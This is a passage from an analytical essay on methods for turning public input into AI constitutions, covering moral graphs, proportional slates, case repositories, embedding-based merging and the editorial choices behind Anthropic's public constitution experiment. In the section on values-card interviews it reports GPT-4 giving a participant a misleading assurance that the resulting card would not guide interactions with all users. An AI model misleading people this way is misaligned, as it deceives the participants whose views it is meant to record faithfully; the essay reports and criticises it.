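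They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion wants to know what to do. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework. The third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. When someone replied with a rule or slogan, GPT-4 could ask what they had paid attention to when they lived by it, or what a person they admired had paid attention to.

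GPT-4 used the interview to write a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. About 97 per cent of participants got a card, and the median participant took 15 minutes for the whole process.

Cards can separate ideas that a short statement combines. One person who values honesty may attend to the limits of the evidence, another to how listeners could misread their words, and another to whether they are being true to themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues treat these as separate values, whereas participants in the Anthropic experiment could only agree, disagree or pass on "The AI should be honest".

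An interview can also change what someone said. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the method as filtering out ideological slogans to reveal the criteria underneath. In an interview published by Klingefjord and colleagues, a participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that a girl considering one should do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 turned the conversation into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card omits the participant's view that abortion is wrong. The participant objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, and the participant accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". The published card has no such condition. GPT-4's assurance was also misleading, because the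 project was meant to build a shared guide for training models.

### How the moral graph relates values

Klingefjord and colleagues describe three ways to reconcile two values. Each value may suit a different context, such as comforting a frightened user or informing a curious one. One value may correct an error or omission in the other. Or a third value may balance the two, for instance by showing when honesty should come before tact.

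They record corrections and balances as arrows in a network called a *moral graph*. An arrow from one value to another means that most participants who judged the pair thought the second was wiser in a particular context. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly to mean that someone who has learned to choose by the second value no longer needs the first in that context.

Participants made these judgements by reading stories GPT-4 wrote about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. In the parenting scenario, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain, since both aim at a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity achieves it more effectively. They did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because neither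 clarifies or balances the other, so the graph keeps both without an arrow between them.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them, to find the leading values in each context. If participants judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A, the support that A gained over B also counts towards D. This assumes that such judgements carry over from one pair to the next. The researchers think this holds for at least one step but needs more research.

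The researchers hoped that PageRank would help the values of people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common of their 20 values was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. However, it came up in only 22 per cent of the 60 interviews, so the result shows that one value held by some experienced participants did well, but provides little evidence about the other 19.

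### Duplicate cards and missing conflicts

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. If every participant who reached a card contributed one, about 485 cards were reduced to 85 values, an average of nearly six people per value. Most of the reduction came from a deduplication step that ran during the interviews.

Whenever GPT-4 wrote a new card, software looked for earlier cards with similar lists of things to attend to, ignoring their titles. A language model then judged whether any of them expressed the same value. Two cards counted as the same only if they met four conditions:

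- Someone following either list would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- The author of one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- Both cards had roughly the same level of detail.
- The authors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight that both cards should correct.

If the model found a match, the participant saw the earlier card and said how well it represented what they cared about. Otherwise, the new card joined the pool. This improved on the Anthropic experiment, whose organisers never asked participants about a merger. When Klingefjord and colleagues checked with participants afterwards, 95 per cent felt that the deduplicated card represented them well. But those with a match saw someone else's card before the one written from their own interview, which may have made small differences harder to notice. The order of interviews also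 mattered, because the first person to express a value set its wording for everyone who came later.

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the graph. A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to where it started, as when people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B and A wiser than C. The researchers ignored the arrows in that cycle when they combined the results, and they take the near absence of cycles as a sign that participants built a coherent graph.

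However, a sparse graph has few chances to form a cycle, and 100 arrows connect less than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values. Even three values that were all connected would form a cycle only a quarter of the time if the arrows pointed in random directions. GPT-4 also influenced the directions, because it was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. If its stories consistently favoured the same kinds of value, the graph would contain few cycles whatever the participants thought. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could carry the model's biases, and suggest replacing them with participants' own.

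The graph also leaves out some conflicts. About 4 per cent of the time, two values clashed, participants found no wiser or balancing value, and the researchers made no recommendation between them. They argue that most other conflicts were illusory, because one side had offered a slogan or the values belonged to different contexts. The low figure therefore depends partly on what counts as a value. The participant who called abortion murder probably disagreed with many others about abortion, but "Religious Adherence" does not necessarily conflict with their cards.

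Whether the graph shows a conflict also depends on the contexts, which a language model wrote, such as "When advising someone in distress". If comfort and medical facts are the leading values in two separate contexts, the graph shows no conflict between them, but a frightened user asking about an abortion may fit both contexts.

One result raises doubts about how closely the values are tied to their contexts. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3 per cent of the others. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. The result could also mean that the cards are less specific than they look, or that a difference exists but did not show because the software had picked cards similar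 to the participant's own.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing one value that others had voted wiser than theirs and one voted less wise. Elsewhere, they describe the same 89 per cent as endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. This is a stronger claim, since people can think they lost fairly without changing their minds. The researchers also ran two Polis conversations with 300 people each, and the moral graph scored higher on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

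### A short list that represents groups in proportion

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements, called a *slate*, meant to represent people roughly as a proportional parliament does, with more places for larger groups. The paper defines what such a slate has to guarantee. The method does not judge which view is wiser.

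Suppose $n$ people share a slate of $k$ statements. Each statement stands for an equal number of people, about $n/k$, and $\omega(i)$ is the statement that stands for person $i$. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if there is some way of assigning people to statements that leaves no group $S$ with the following complaint, for any possible statement $\alpha$ and any rating level $\theta$:

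$$|S|\ge\frac{n}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta>u_i(\omega(i))\ \text{ for every } i\in S$$

Here $u_i$ is the rating that person $i$ gives a statement. A group can complain if it is large enough to deserve a place and all its members would rate the same statement at or above some level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level.

In an invented survey, 100 people say how a chatbot should handle politics. The slate has five places, so a group needs 20 members to deserve one. Forty people want the chatbot to present both sides, 20 want it to decline, 20 want it to give its own opinion, and 20 want it only to link to sources. Each person approves only of statements that express their own view. A slate with two statements in favor of presenting both sides and one for each of the other views meets the guarantee. Declining and giving an opinion contradict each other,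 but each has enough supporters for a place.

The slate needs two statements about presenting both sides, because each statement can represent only 20 of the 40 people who want that. A third would be redundant, and if it replaced the statement about declining, the 20 people who want the chatbot to decline would be left with statements they reject and could complain. An older guarantee, justified representation, lets any number of people share a statement, so even the second would be unnecessary. Fish and colleagues rejected that guarantee because it allows a slate to give two thirds of the people one statement and the remaining third two.

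Repetition on a balanced slate therefore reflects how many people hold a view, whereas in the Anthropic experiment it depended on how many wordings of a view the moderators accepted.

The guarantee is limited because it protects large groups but not every member of them. A complaint needs at least 20 people, so a group of 19 cannot make one, and satisfying one member of a group of 20 is enough to prevent one.

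To build the slate, a language model first looks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating among the 100 people. The 20 who rate it highest are assigned that statement and removed, and the process repeats with the other 80. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at $\theta$ or higher. Until one of them is removed, the process can still choose that statement, so whatever it chooses must have a 20th-best rating of at least $\theta$. The first of them to be removed therefore rates their assigned statement at $\theta$ or higher, so the 20 cannot all end up with statements they rate below $\theta$.

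*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. But the proof assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and finds the best of all possible statements. In a test on a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 87 per cent of the time.

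### What the slates contained

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and produced a slate of five statements from their answers. A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Seventy-five people said their statement captured their opinion perfectly, and 18 said mostly.

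Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control of their data, and the other was about avoiding false information. This fits the responses, since 72 of the first 100 people had raised privacy or control. But the topic may have been easy. GPT-4 had written an example statement about letting users opt out before it was given anyone's answers, and 49 of the first 100 people said it captured their opinion perfectly. The slate's 75 is better, though part of the gain comes from giving people five statements to match instead of one. Four of the seven people the slate represented poorly did not trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, but too few people shared this view for it to deserve a place on the slate.

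For a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues chose a more divisive topic, abortion. The new slate had three statements, which they call "very similar", saying that abortion should be legal and a woman's own choice, one saying it should be illegal in most cases, and one in between. The 20 people assigned to the statement against legal abortion were very critical of the three in favour.

They checked the proportions by matching the participants to five example statements written beforehand. About 60 of the 100 agreed most with one of the two statements in favour of legal abortion, so three of the five places was about right for this group. When GPT-4o was given all the survey responses and told to write five *different* beliefs, only two of its statements supported legal abortion without a time limit, so avoiding repetition left the largest group with too few places.

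About eight people agreed most with a statement allowing abortion in the first trimester and restricting it afterwards. No statement on the slate clearly represented them, and the guarantee did not require one. With 13 statements on the slate, a united group of eight would be large enough to be guaranteed one, so which minorities are guaranteed a statement depends on how many statements the organisers include.

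The sequel to *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the total number of words in a slate instead of fixing the number of statements. In its example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each opinion would satisfy the older guarantee but make the opinions look equally common. The balanced version of the guarantee requires statements for the majority opinion to take up nine tenths of the words.

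They also proved how far the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If it misjudges ratings by up to $\beta$ points, and the statements it writes fall short by up to $\delta$ points, a group can complain only if its members each lose more than $2\beta+\delta$ points. If the statements it finds have only a fraction $\gamma$ of the best statement's supporters, the group must also be $1/\gamma$ times as large. With $\beta=\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, a group in the example of 100 people would need 25 members instead of 20, each more than three points worse off. Three points is a lot on a scale of six or seven, but the slates did better in simulations than this worst case.

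Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. On each set, their slate had a higher average rating than the slates from four simpler methods (3.39 to 3.87 out of 6, against 2.54 to 3.28). GPT-4o gave these ratings because the researchers could not ask the people who had written the texts. The researchers used a different, more expensive procedure to evaluate the slates than to build them, and the two procedures agreed only weakly, so at least one must have estimated people's views poorly.

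### Judging cases instead of rules

The Case Law for AI Policy project, led by a team at the University of Washington, examines how an AI should respond to particular requests. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes four steps for collecting cases. The organisers gather questions that people might ask an AI in some field, and experts identify the features that matter. A language model then varies the cases, and members of the public judge and improve them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author has since started working with the team, the researchers also wrote five types of response, ranging from a warning that the request violates content policy to a specific answer with facts.

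The main argument for keeping conflicting views and relating them is that people can agree on a case without agreeing on a principle. Two people might both want a chatbot to tell a tenant how to recover a deposit, one because information should be free and the other because tenants are at a disadvantage. They would probably struggle to agree on a rule, but they do not need one to settle this case.

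Cases can also reveal disagreements behind a popular rule. In a hypothetical example, 90 per cent of people agree that an AI should be helpful but avoid dangerous advice. If a user asks a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, though, half might want it to give a specific answer and half might want it to refer the user to a pharmacist. Changing the details of the case could show why they disagree. If nearly everyone wants a specific answer for a nurse and a referral for a 15-year-old, the disagreement is about what to assume when the user's identity is unknown.

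Near-duplicates are useful here because the organisers want people to judge the small difference between two cases. Opposite judgements can also both be kept if the cases differ in a relevant feature. But someone has to decide which features are relevant, and in this process the experts do so before the public sees the varied cases. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the approach because organisers have to decide in advance who counts as an expert. It is not obvious that their own method, in which a language model chooses the contexts, is better.

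It is also hard to infer people's reasons from their judgement on a case. The two people who agreed about the tenant might disagree about a landlord who asks how to keep a deposit, and training a model only on the first case would not settle how it should answer the second.

### From kept disagreements to a model's answer

Even a slate with opposed statements involves editing. In the abortion study, the language model was instructed to leave out of each group's statement any point on which the group's members fundamentally disagreed. Each statement was therefore meant to express a consensus, as in the Anthropic experiment, but among a smaller group of people with similar views. The slate kept the differences between groups but lost many of those within them.

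Someone would then have to turn the slate into instructions for a model. If a developer used the five abortion statements as principles in Constitutional AI, the grader would draw one at random for each comparison. Suppose it compares an answer that argues for legal abortion with one that argues against it. It gives the first a probability of 0.9 under each of the three statements in favour, 0.1 under the statement against, and 0.5 under the one in between. The labels average 0.66, so the model learns to argue for the majority's view. The minority statement stays on the slate but only weakens the model's preference.

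A developer could instead train the model to describe all the views on the slate, perhaps in proportion to their support. That makes sense for a question about what people think, but it would not settle whether a chatbot should decline to discuss politics or give an opinion. The developer could also let users choose, as most participants in Recursive Public's Taiwanese discussion wanted, or go back to a single text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes writing such a text by treating the choice of each token, a word or part of a word, as a public decision. Each option would produce a different chatbot from the same slate, and the guarantee of representation covers only the slate.

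Klingefjord and colleagues also left training for future work, but they describe how it might work. At each turn of a conversation, software would identify the context and retrieve the highest-ranked value for it, and a person or language model would rate possible responses by how well they followed that value. The lower-ranked values would stay in the graph, where anyone could inspect them, but would not affect that answer. They expect questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses to appear as cycles in the graph, which their process can't resolve. For these, they suggest training separate models for different users or choosing between the values by another method, such as a vote.

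## Can software merge statements more reliably than people?

Three people could merge the statements in the Anthropic experiment by hand because only about 113 had passed the cut-off. A process with many thousands of statements would need software. Some grant projects had already used a language model for part of this work. For example, GPT-4 drafted the clauses for Collective Dialogues. Researchers have since built methods that turn raw input into a finished constitution with hardly any human editing. Nobody appears to have compared software's mergers with people's on the same statements, so there is only indirect evidence about which is more reliable.

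### From sentences to clusters

Most of these methods start with an embedding model, which turns each statement into a vector, a long list of numbers. Statements with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two statements' vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An algorithm then sorts statements with similar vectors into clusters. With *k-means*, the organisers choose the number of clusters in advance. If they choose too few, unrelated statements end up together, and if they choose too many, duplicates end up apart. With *hierarchical clustering*, they instead set a distance threshold, and the algorithm joins clusters until the remaining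 ones are farther apart than the threshold. The software then either keeps one statement from each cluster or has a language model write a new one.

### Opposites that look alike

Suppose participants submit "The AI should answer medical questions" and "The AI should not answer medical questions". The sentences differ by one word, so their vectors probably lie close together. If the software keeps one statement from their cluster at random, one side of the disagreement is lost. If a language model summarises the cluster, it might write "The AI should handle medical questions with care". Both sides could accept that statement, but it would give a grader little guidance.

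*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether embedding models can tell the two sides of an argument apart. Three models were instructed to find arguments that supported or attacked a claim. With the best of the three, 39.7 per cent of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training on pairs of opposed arguments cut this to 2 per cent, but on another dataset it raised the share of results that took the requested side on the wrong topic from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent.

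Searching for arguments and clustering statements are different tasks, but both depend on the same kind of vectors. Organisers can avoid much of the problem by holding the vote before clustering, since a high cut-off leaves few opposing statements for the software to confuse. Methods that cluster raw input don't filter out these opposites first.

### What summaries leave out

An accurate summary can also omit a specific requirement. If a cluster contains three statements that an AI should respect privacy and a fourth that it should delete health information after each conversation, "The AI should respect users' privacy" covers all four but leaves out the deletion requirement, the only one specific enough to check.

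Views held by few people are especially at risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of how well language models summarise written opinions, which resemble Polis statements without the votes. For each of ten questions, the models summarised the opinions of 300 Americans. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. In a comparison of 18 models, the summaries systematically under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions also affected the results. The paper cites Small and colleagues, the developers of Polis, who gave a similar warning about minority views in 2023.

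Language models were also poor at checking the summaries. The correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. The researchers trained a specialised judge that did better, at about 0.48, and used it to compare the 18 models. The finding about minorities therefore depends partly on a judge whose ratings often differ from people's. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists representing diverse views without "false consensus" as a research priority.

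### Inferring principles from choices

Constitutional AI uses principles to choose between responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with choices that people or models have already made and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

A language model first receives a pair of responses and the person's choice between them, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite response. It treats each pair separately, so it proposes many principles more than once. The software sorts the principles into clusters with k-means and keeps one at random from each. A language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second, or neither if it is irrelevant. By default, the software discards principles that are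 relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones, and the top few become the constitution.

In one test, Findeis and colleagues invented three rules (prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream) and made 30 pairs with choices that followed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reproduced 87 per cent of the choices when given the constitutions their method produced, and 38 per cent without them.

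The researchers also switched off parts of the method to see which mattered. Agreement with the original choices changed little when they left the duplicates in:

| Dataset | Full method | Duplicates left in | No testing of principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules on neutral topics | 86.7% | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| Rules the model already favours | 92.2% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| The same rules reversed | 84.4% | 83.9% | 31.1% |
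| People's choices, reversed | 66.4% | 70.0% | 40.8% |

All four differences in the middle column are small compared with the variation between runs. The paper's text swaps the first two datasets, so the numbers are more reliable. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repetition may help a model follow principles it would otherwise resist, which might explain the last row. They still recommend removing duplicates in most cases.

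Testing the principles mattered far more, but it is also the hardest step to apply to a public constitution. The software can test a principle only against a record of choices, and statements on Polis come without one. Even with such a record, a principle can fit people's choices without being one they would endorse. In two large datasets, a principle favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 to 58 per cent of the choices to which it applied. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may fit the data without being the reason for anyone's choice, and that very different constitutions can fit equally well.

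### Adding people's reasons and values

*Beyond Preferences*, a paper by researchers at Duke University, describes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method meant to reduce this guesswork by using the reasons people gave for their choices. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses politely ask for clarification. From the choice alone, a model might infer that the annotator preferred the more detailed response. The annotator actually chose it because the other response seemed dismissive in asking the user to rephrase the question in English.

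The method also uses general statements of what people want from AI. The researchers argue that reasons for particular choices tend to miss dangers that rarely come up in ordinary conversation, or that models have already learned to avoid. They found words related to fairness in 11.5 per cent of the general statements and 0.7 per cent of the reasons.

A language model splits and rewrites the input as separate principles, and the software clusters them. The model then summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster. Summarising entire large clusters sometimes produced long lists of details, so the researchers limited the model to these five and instructed it not to list every detail. This kept the resulting principles short, but the model never receives unusual demands at the edge of a large cluster.

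The method scores the two kinds of principle differently. For a principle derived from reasons, the score is

$$\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant comparisons}+9}$$

A principle that applies to nine comparisons and is right in all of them scores 0.5, while one that is right in 700 out of 1,000 scores 0.69. The added 9 guards against lucky guesses, but it also favours broad principles over specific ones.

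General statements have no choices to test them against, so the software ranks their clusters by how tightly the vectors are packed, as a stand-in for consensus. A tight cluster may only show that a few people used similar words, whereas group-aware consensus is at least based on votes. The clustering is meant to give proportional representation, but the researchers set the number of clusters by assuming that each would represent at least three statements. One or two people with an unusual concern may therefore get no cluster of their own.

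The finished constitution took five principles from each source. It still has some overlap, since one principle is to give factual and accurate information and another is not to give false or harmful information. It also has no principle on privacy, although a participant quoted in the paper named user privacy among the most important principles. Privacy may have been lost in the summaries or in the final selection of only ten principles.

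### A better list of equally good principles

The researchers recruited 101 people to compare this grounded constitution with one of the same length from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 51 who saw both in full, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the US. On moral grounding, 43 rated it higher and two rated it lower. On coherence, 25 rated it higher, nine rated it lower and the rest rated the two equally.

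The other 50 people each saw six principles, three from each list, without the rest of the constitution. They rated the two sets almost equally. On a five-point scale, personal agreement averaged 4.4 for the grounded principles and 4.6 for the others. The grounded principles scored slightly lower on all nine questions, with the largest gap, a quarter of a point, on fairness.

The text of the losing constitution suggests why. Its principles include giving a detailed, well-explained answer, providing detailed informative content, and using clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration. Few people would object to any of these, but they repeat one another and leave out honesty and fairness. People who rate principles one at a time cannot account for what the list is missing. Factual accuracy was the most common reason for preferring one list over the other, but when people rated the 20 principles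 individually, a typical principle about accuracy ranked only in the middle.

Votes on Polis have the same limitation, so a list of the highest-scoring statements can be repetitive and incomplete even if every statement on it is popular. Clifford and colleagues found a similar problem when software selected principles by their individual scores. In one example, five of the first ten principles were about giving specific details or concrete examples. They got a more varied list by adding, at each step, the principle that most improved the majority vote of the whole list. The two approaches were about equally accurate on new data, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the repetition.

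The Duke study is weaker evidence about merging. Participants may have preferred the grounded constitution because it drew on an extra source rich in ethical concerns, regardless of how well the software merged the input. Ratings of single principles were also so high that they left little room for differences. Neither constitution was the work of human editors, so the study did not compare software with people.

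### Comparing principles by their effects

Instead of comparing wording, Kyrychenko and colleagues adapted a method that psychologists use to shorten questionnaires, which removes questions that people answer in much the same way. In their version, the questions are principles, and the answers are the choices a language model makes under them.

A model chose between two responses in 1,800 cases under each of 185 principles. Researchers then linked principles whose results were correlated and removed those that were redundant, did not fall reliably into the same group when the analysis was repeated, or had weak links to the others, which left 14. Comparing the model's choices is arguably a better test of redundancy for Constitutional AI than comparing wording, because two principles that always lead to the same choice have the same effect on training.

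The results are less convincing as a summary of what the public wants. The 14 principles include none of the 20 most popular statements from the Anthropic experiment, but they do include a principle about helping users make other people do what they want. The method did not take popularity into account, so organisers would have to apply it only to statements that had already passed a vote. It also kept two principles that look like duplicates, one putting humanity's wellbeing and the other the good of humanity before the assistant's interests.

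It also grouped opposites together, putting the seed statements that ranked liberty above the common good with those that ranked the common good above liberty. One reason may be that the model's choices depended only partly on the principle. In a separate check, the model picked the intended response 90 per cent of the time under the relevant principle and 77 per cent under principles written for other questions. Kyrychenko and colleagues say this is mainly because many principles also suited questions they weren't written for.

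### Software and manual merging compared

Merging by software is easier to repeat than merging by people, but it does not always give the same result. Hierarchical clustering should produce the same groups from the same vectors and threshold, while language models' answers vary. Clifford and colleagues had models apply the same principles to the same pairs of responses. When a model judged a principle relevant in two runs, it favoured the same response about 81 per cent of the time. Different models agreed with one another about 72 per cent of the time. The principles that models wrote also varied. From the same dataset, one model produced principles about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, and another produced principles about cash flow and regular maintenance. Each constitution reproduced about 66 per cent of the choices in new cases.

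Such variation is at least cheap to measure. Findeis and colleagues ran most of their experiments six times and estimated that repeating the main ones would cost about $52. Nobody appears to have repeated the manual merging in the Anthropic experiment with different people.

Software and people also tend to make different errors. Software is unlikely to copy statements into the wrong row of a table, as the Anthropic organisers did, but it can put a statement in the same cluster as its opposite, which a careful reader would notice at once. A language model that rewrites the cluster can also broaden a rule, as the organisers did when they merged the statements on racism and sexism.

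People and software can both leave a record of their merges for others to inspect. Software can save the equivalent of the Anthropic organisers' merging table for every cluster, along with the exact settings, however large the process. But the distance between two vectors doesn't explain why "fair" and "impartial" belong together, and the algorithm can't give a reason as a person could.

People also choose the software's settings. The Duke researchers used a threshold of 0.42 for their main clustering because they found it appropriate in experiments, and a stricter 0.3 for a later round. A slightly different threshold could change whether fairness and equality count as one idea or two. The researchers also chose to take half the principles from each source, to stop at ten, and to tell the model to leave out details. These choices are easier to describe and change than a conversation among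 three editors, but they are judgements about what the public's statements have in common.

Participants can check some of these judgements, as they did with matching values cards in Democratic Fine-Tuning. Grounded Constitutional AI has no such step. It describes its result as only a candidate for people to discuss and ratify, because the software scored principles that none of them had seen.

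## How much of the result did the organisers decide?

Participants in the Anthropic experiment never ratified the finished constitution. Their votes showed which of 275 statements had broad support, but the organisers chose those 275, set the cut-off, merged similar statements and reworded the results. Only some of these choices could have changed the constitution much.

### Which choices could have changed the constitution

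The largest cut came from moderation, which the Collective Intelligence Project carried out alone, removing 852 of the 1,127 statements. Its moderators could have removed only spam and abuse and let voters judge the rest, but the scores would have been less reliable. Spreading the same votes over all 1,127 statements would have given each about 34 votes instead of 139, roughly doubling the standard error of a score near the cut-off from about 0.05 to 0.10. Organisers who want accurate scores therefore have to reject many statements or recruit many more voters. A second moderator would have shown how often two people made the same decision, without reducing the number of votes per statement.

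The result was sensitive to the exact cut-off. About 113 of the 275 statements scored above 0.723 and half scored above 0.70, so a cut-off of 0.70 would have admitted about 25 more. The organisers also considered keeping every statement and drawing the popular ones more often in training. The average score was 0.64 and the highest was 0.96, so if they had made the chance of drawing a statement proportional to its group-aware consensus (GAC), the statements below the cut-off would have made up between 38 and 54 per cent of the draws. Those statements include both of the contradictory rankings of liberty and the common good.

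Applying the same weights to only the statements that passed would have changed little, because the highest score is just a third above the cut-off. To give the principles meaningfully different weights, the organisers would have had to ask participants how much they cared about each one.

Where the organisers drew the boundaries between similar ideas mattered more. They sorted 72 statements into 16 themes and made 34 principles from them. With one principle per theme, the constitution would have had about 57 principles, and with no merging it would have had about 113. The 41 or so statements with no near-duplicates make up 55 per cent of the draws from the actual constitution. They would have made up 72 per cent of the draws from the shorter list and 36 per cent from the longer one.

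The effect of the rewording is harder to estimate because nobody appears to have trained a model on the participants' own words for comparison.

The organisers also chose the training prompts, which affected how much each principle could matter. A principle about disability access, for example, has little effect if hardly any prompts involve disability. In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues call it "likely a mistake" to have used the same prompts for both constitutions, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. They noticed the problem too late to fix it.

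These choices matter less if a constitution's exact content has little effect on the model. The public constitution and Anthropic's own share only about half their concepts. Yet Huang and colleagues found that the models trained on them scored within half a percentage point of each other in tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and that people found them about equally helpful. Moving the cut-off slightly would probably not have changed those results. But the tests did not measure whether the models followed their principles, and the two models sometimes gave very different answers, as with the scary story.

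### Nobody voted on the merged wording

Of the 75 principles, 23 combine the wording of two or more statements, and 12 of those combine three or more, according to a new count from the merging table. Participants voted on the original statements but never on the combined principles.

High support for each part does not guarantee high support for the whole. Suppose the organisers merge three statements that each have 85 per cent support, which is about what the cut-off required. If the same 15 per cent of people reject all three, then 85 per cent accept every part. If a different 15 per cent reject each one, 45 per cent reject at least one part and only 55 per cent accept them all. In general, when $k$ statements each have support $a$, the share of people who accept all of them lies between

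$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-k(1-a)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad a$$

The principle on being unbiased and objective is based on four statements. If each had 85 per cent support, the share of people who support all four could be anywhere from 40 to 85 per cent.

The true figure is probably near the top of the range when the statements are close paraphrases, such as those against controlling and ruling humans. It could be much lower for the principle that favours encouraging the common good, inspiring peaceful dialogue and helping communities flourish. Someone might welcome peaceful dialogue but think a chatbot shouldn't try to improve communities.

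Even these limits apply only to people who accept every part of a merged principle. Some might vote for the principle despite disliking one part. Others might accept all the original statements but reject something the organisers added, such as the extension from encouraging racism to encouraging sexism.

The published votes cannot settle the matter, because hardly anyone voted on all the parts. If participants cast 38 votes each on statements chosen at random, the expected number who voted on any particular three is

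$$1{,}002\times\frac{38\times37\times36}{275\times274\times273}\approx 2.5$$

The organisers would have needed a new vote on the merged text.

### What happened to the seed statements

Tracing the 21 seed statements into the constitution gives some support to the organisers' view that the seeds made little difference. Nine survive in recognisable wording:

| Seed: the AI should | Based on Anthropic's constitution? | Did participants' statements on the same idea also pass? |
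|---|---|---|
| be as helpful as possible | No | Yes |
| not say racist or sexist things | No | Yes |
| not cause harm to the user or anyone else | No | Yes |
| act in accordance with universal human equality | Yes | Yes |
| not threaten humanity | Yes | Yes |
| not be threatening or aggressive | Yes | None in the merging table |
| respect rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Yes | None in the merging table |
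| not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes | None in the merging table |
| not give information unless very confident | No | None in the merging table |

Three other seeds only loosely resemble statements in the constitution, and those statements could equally have come from participants. The seeds concern balance on political issues, an AI acting as if it had a human identity, and conspiracy theories.

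Nine of the 21 seed statements (43 per cent) passed, compared with about 41 per cent of the other statements, assuming that the 275 include the seeds, so the seeds had no obvious advantage overall. But all nine were among the 13 seeds that the organisers had not tagged as potentially controversial. The organisers may simply have been good at guessing which rules people would like.

Five of the nine would probably have been represented without any seeds, since participants submitted similar statements that also passed. The seeds most likely made a difference to the principle against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, because no other principle mentions torture or slavery. Participants might have proposed it themselves, but the moderators rejected duplicates, so they could have rejected any statement that repeated the seed. The organisers argue that only the first few voters were especially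 likely to see the seeds, but this doesn't account for the advantage the seeds had over later duplicates.

The seed statements also brought parts of Anthropic's own constitution into the public one. The principle favouring the response that is "least threatening or aggressive" is identical in both documents. Huang and colleagues describe the public constitution as largely "self-generated" and name one exception, a principle inspired by Asimov. Five principles from Anthropic's constitution are also exceptions, but they are too few to explain most of the overlap between the two documents.

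Leaving out the seeds would have been a poor choice, because participants in pilots without them were often confused and proposed statements outside the project's scope. The organisers could instead have given two groups different seeds and compared the results.

### The case against calling the constitution public

The strongest criticism is that the word "public" hides the organisers' great editorial power. A December 2023 policy memo by Anthropic calls the result a "publicly-designed AI constitution". It mentions that the organisers consolidated the submissions, but not that they rejected three quarters of them or that nobody voted on the merged text. A policymaker who read only the memo would probably overestimate how much of the text came from the public.

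A company can also claim democratic legitimacy from a process that does not bind it. The instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". When Anthropic published the results in October 2023, its Claude models still used the constitution the company had written, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes. The memo says the method increases accountability, but participants had no power to reverse an edit or make Anthropic use the result.

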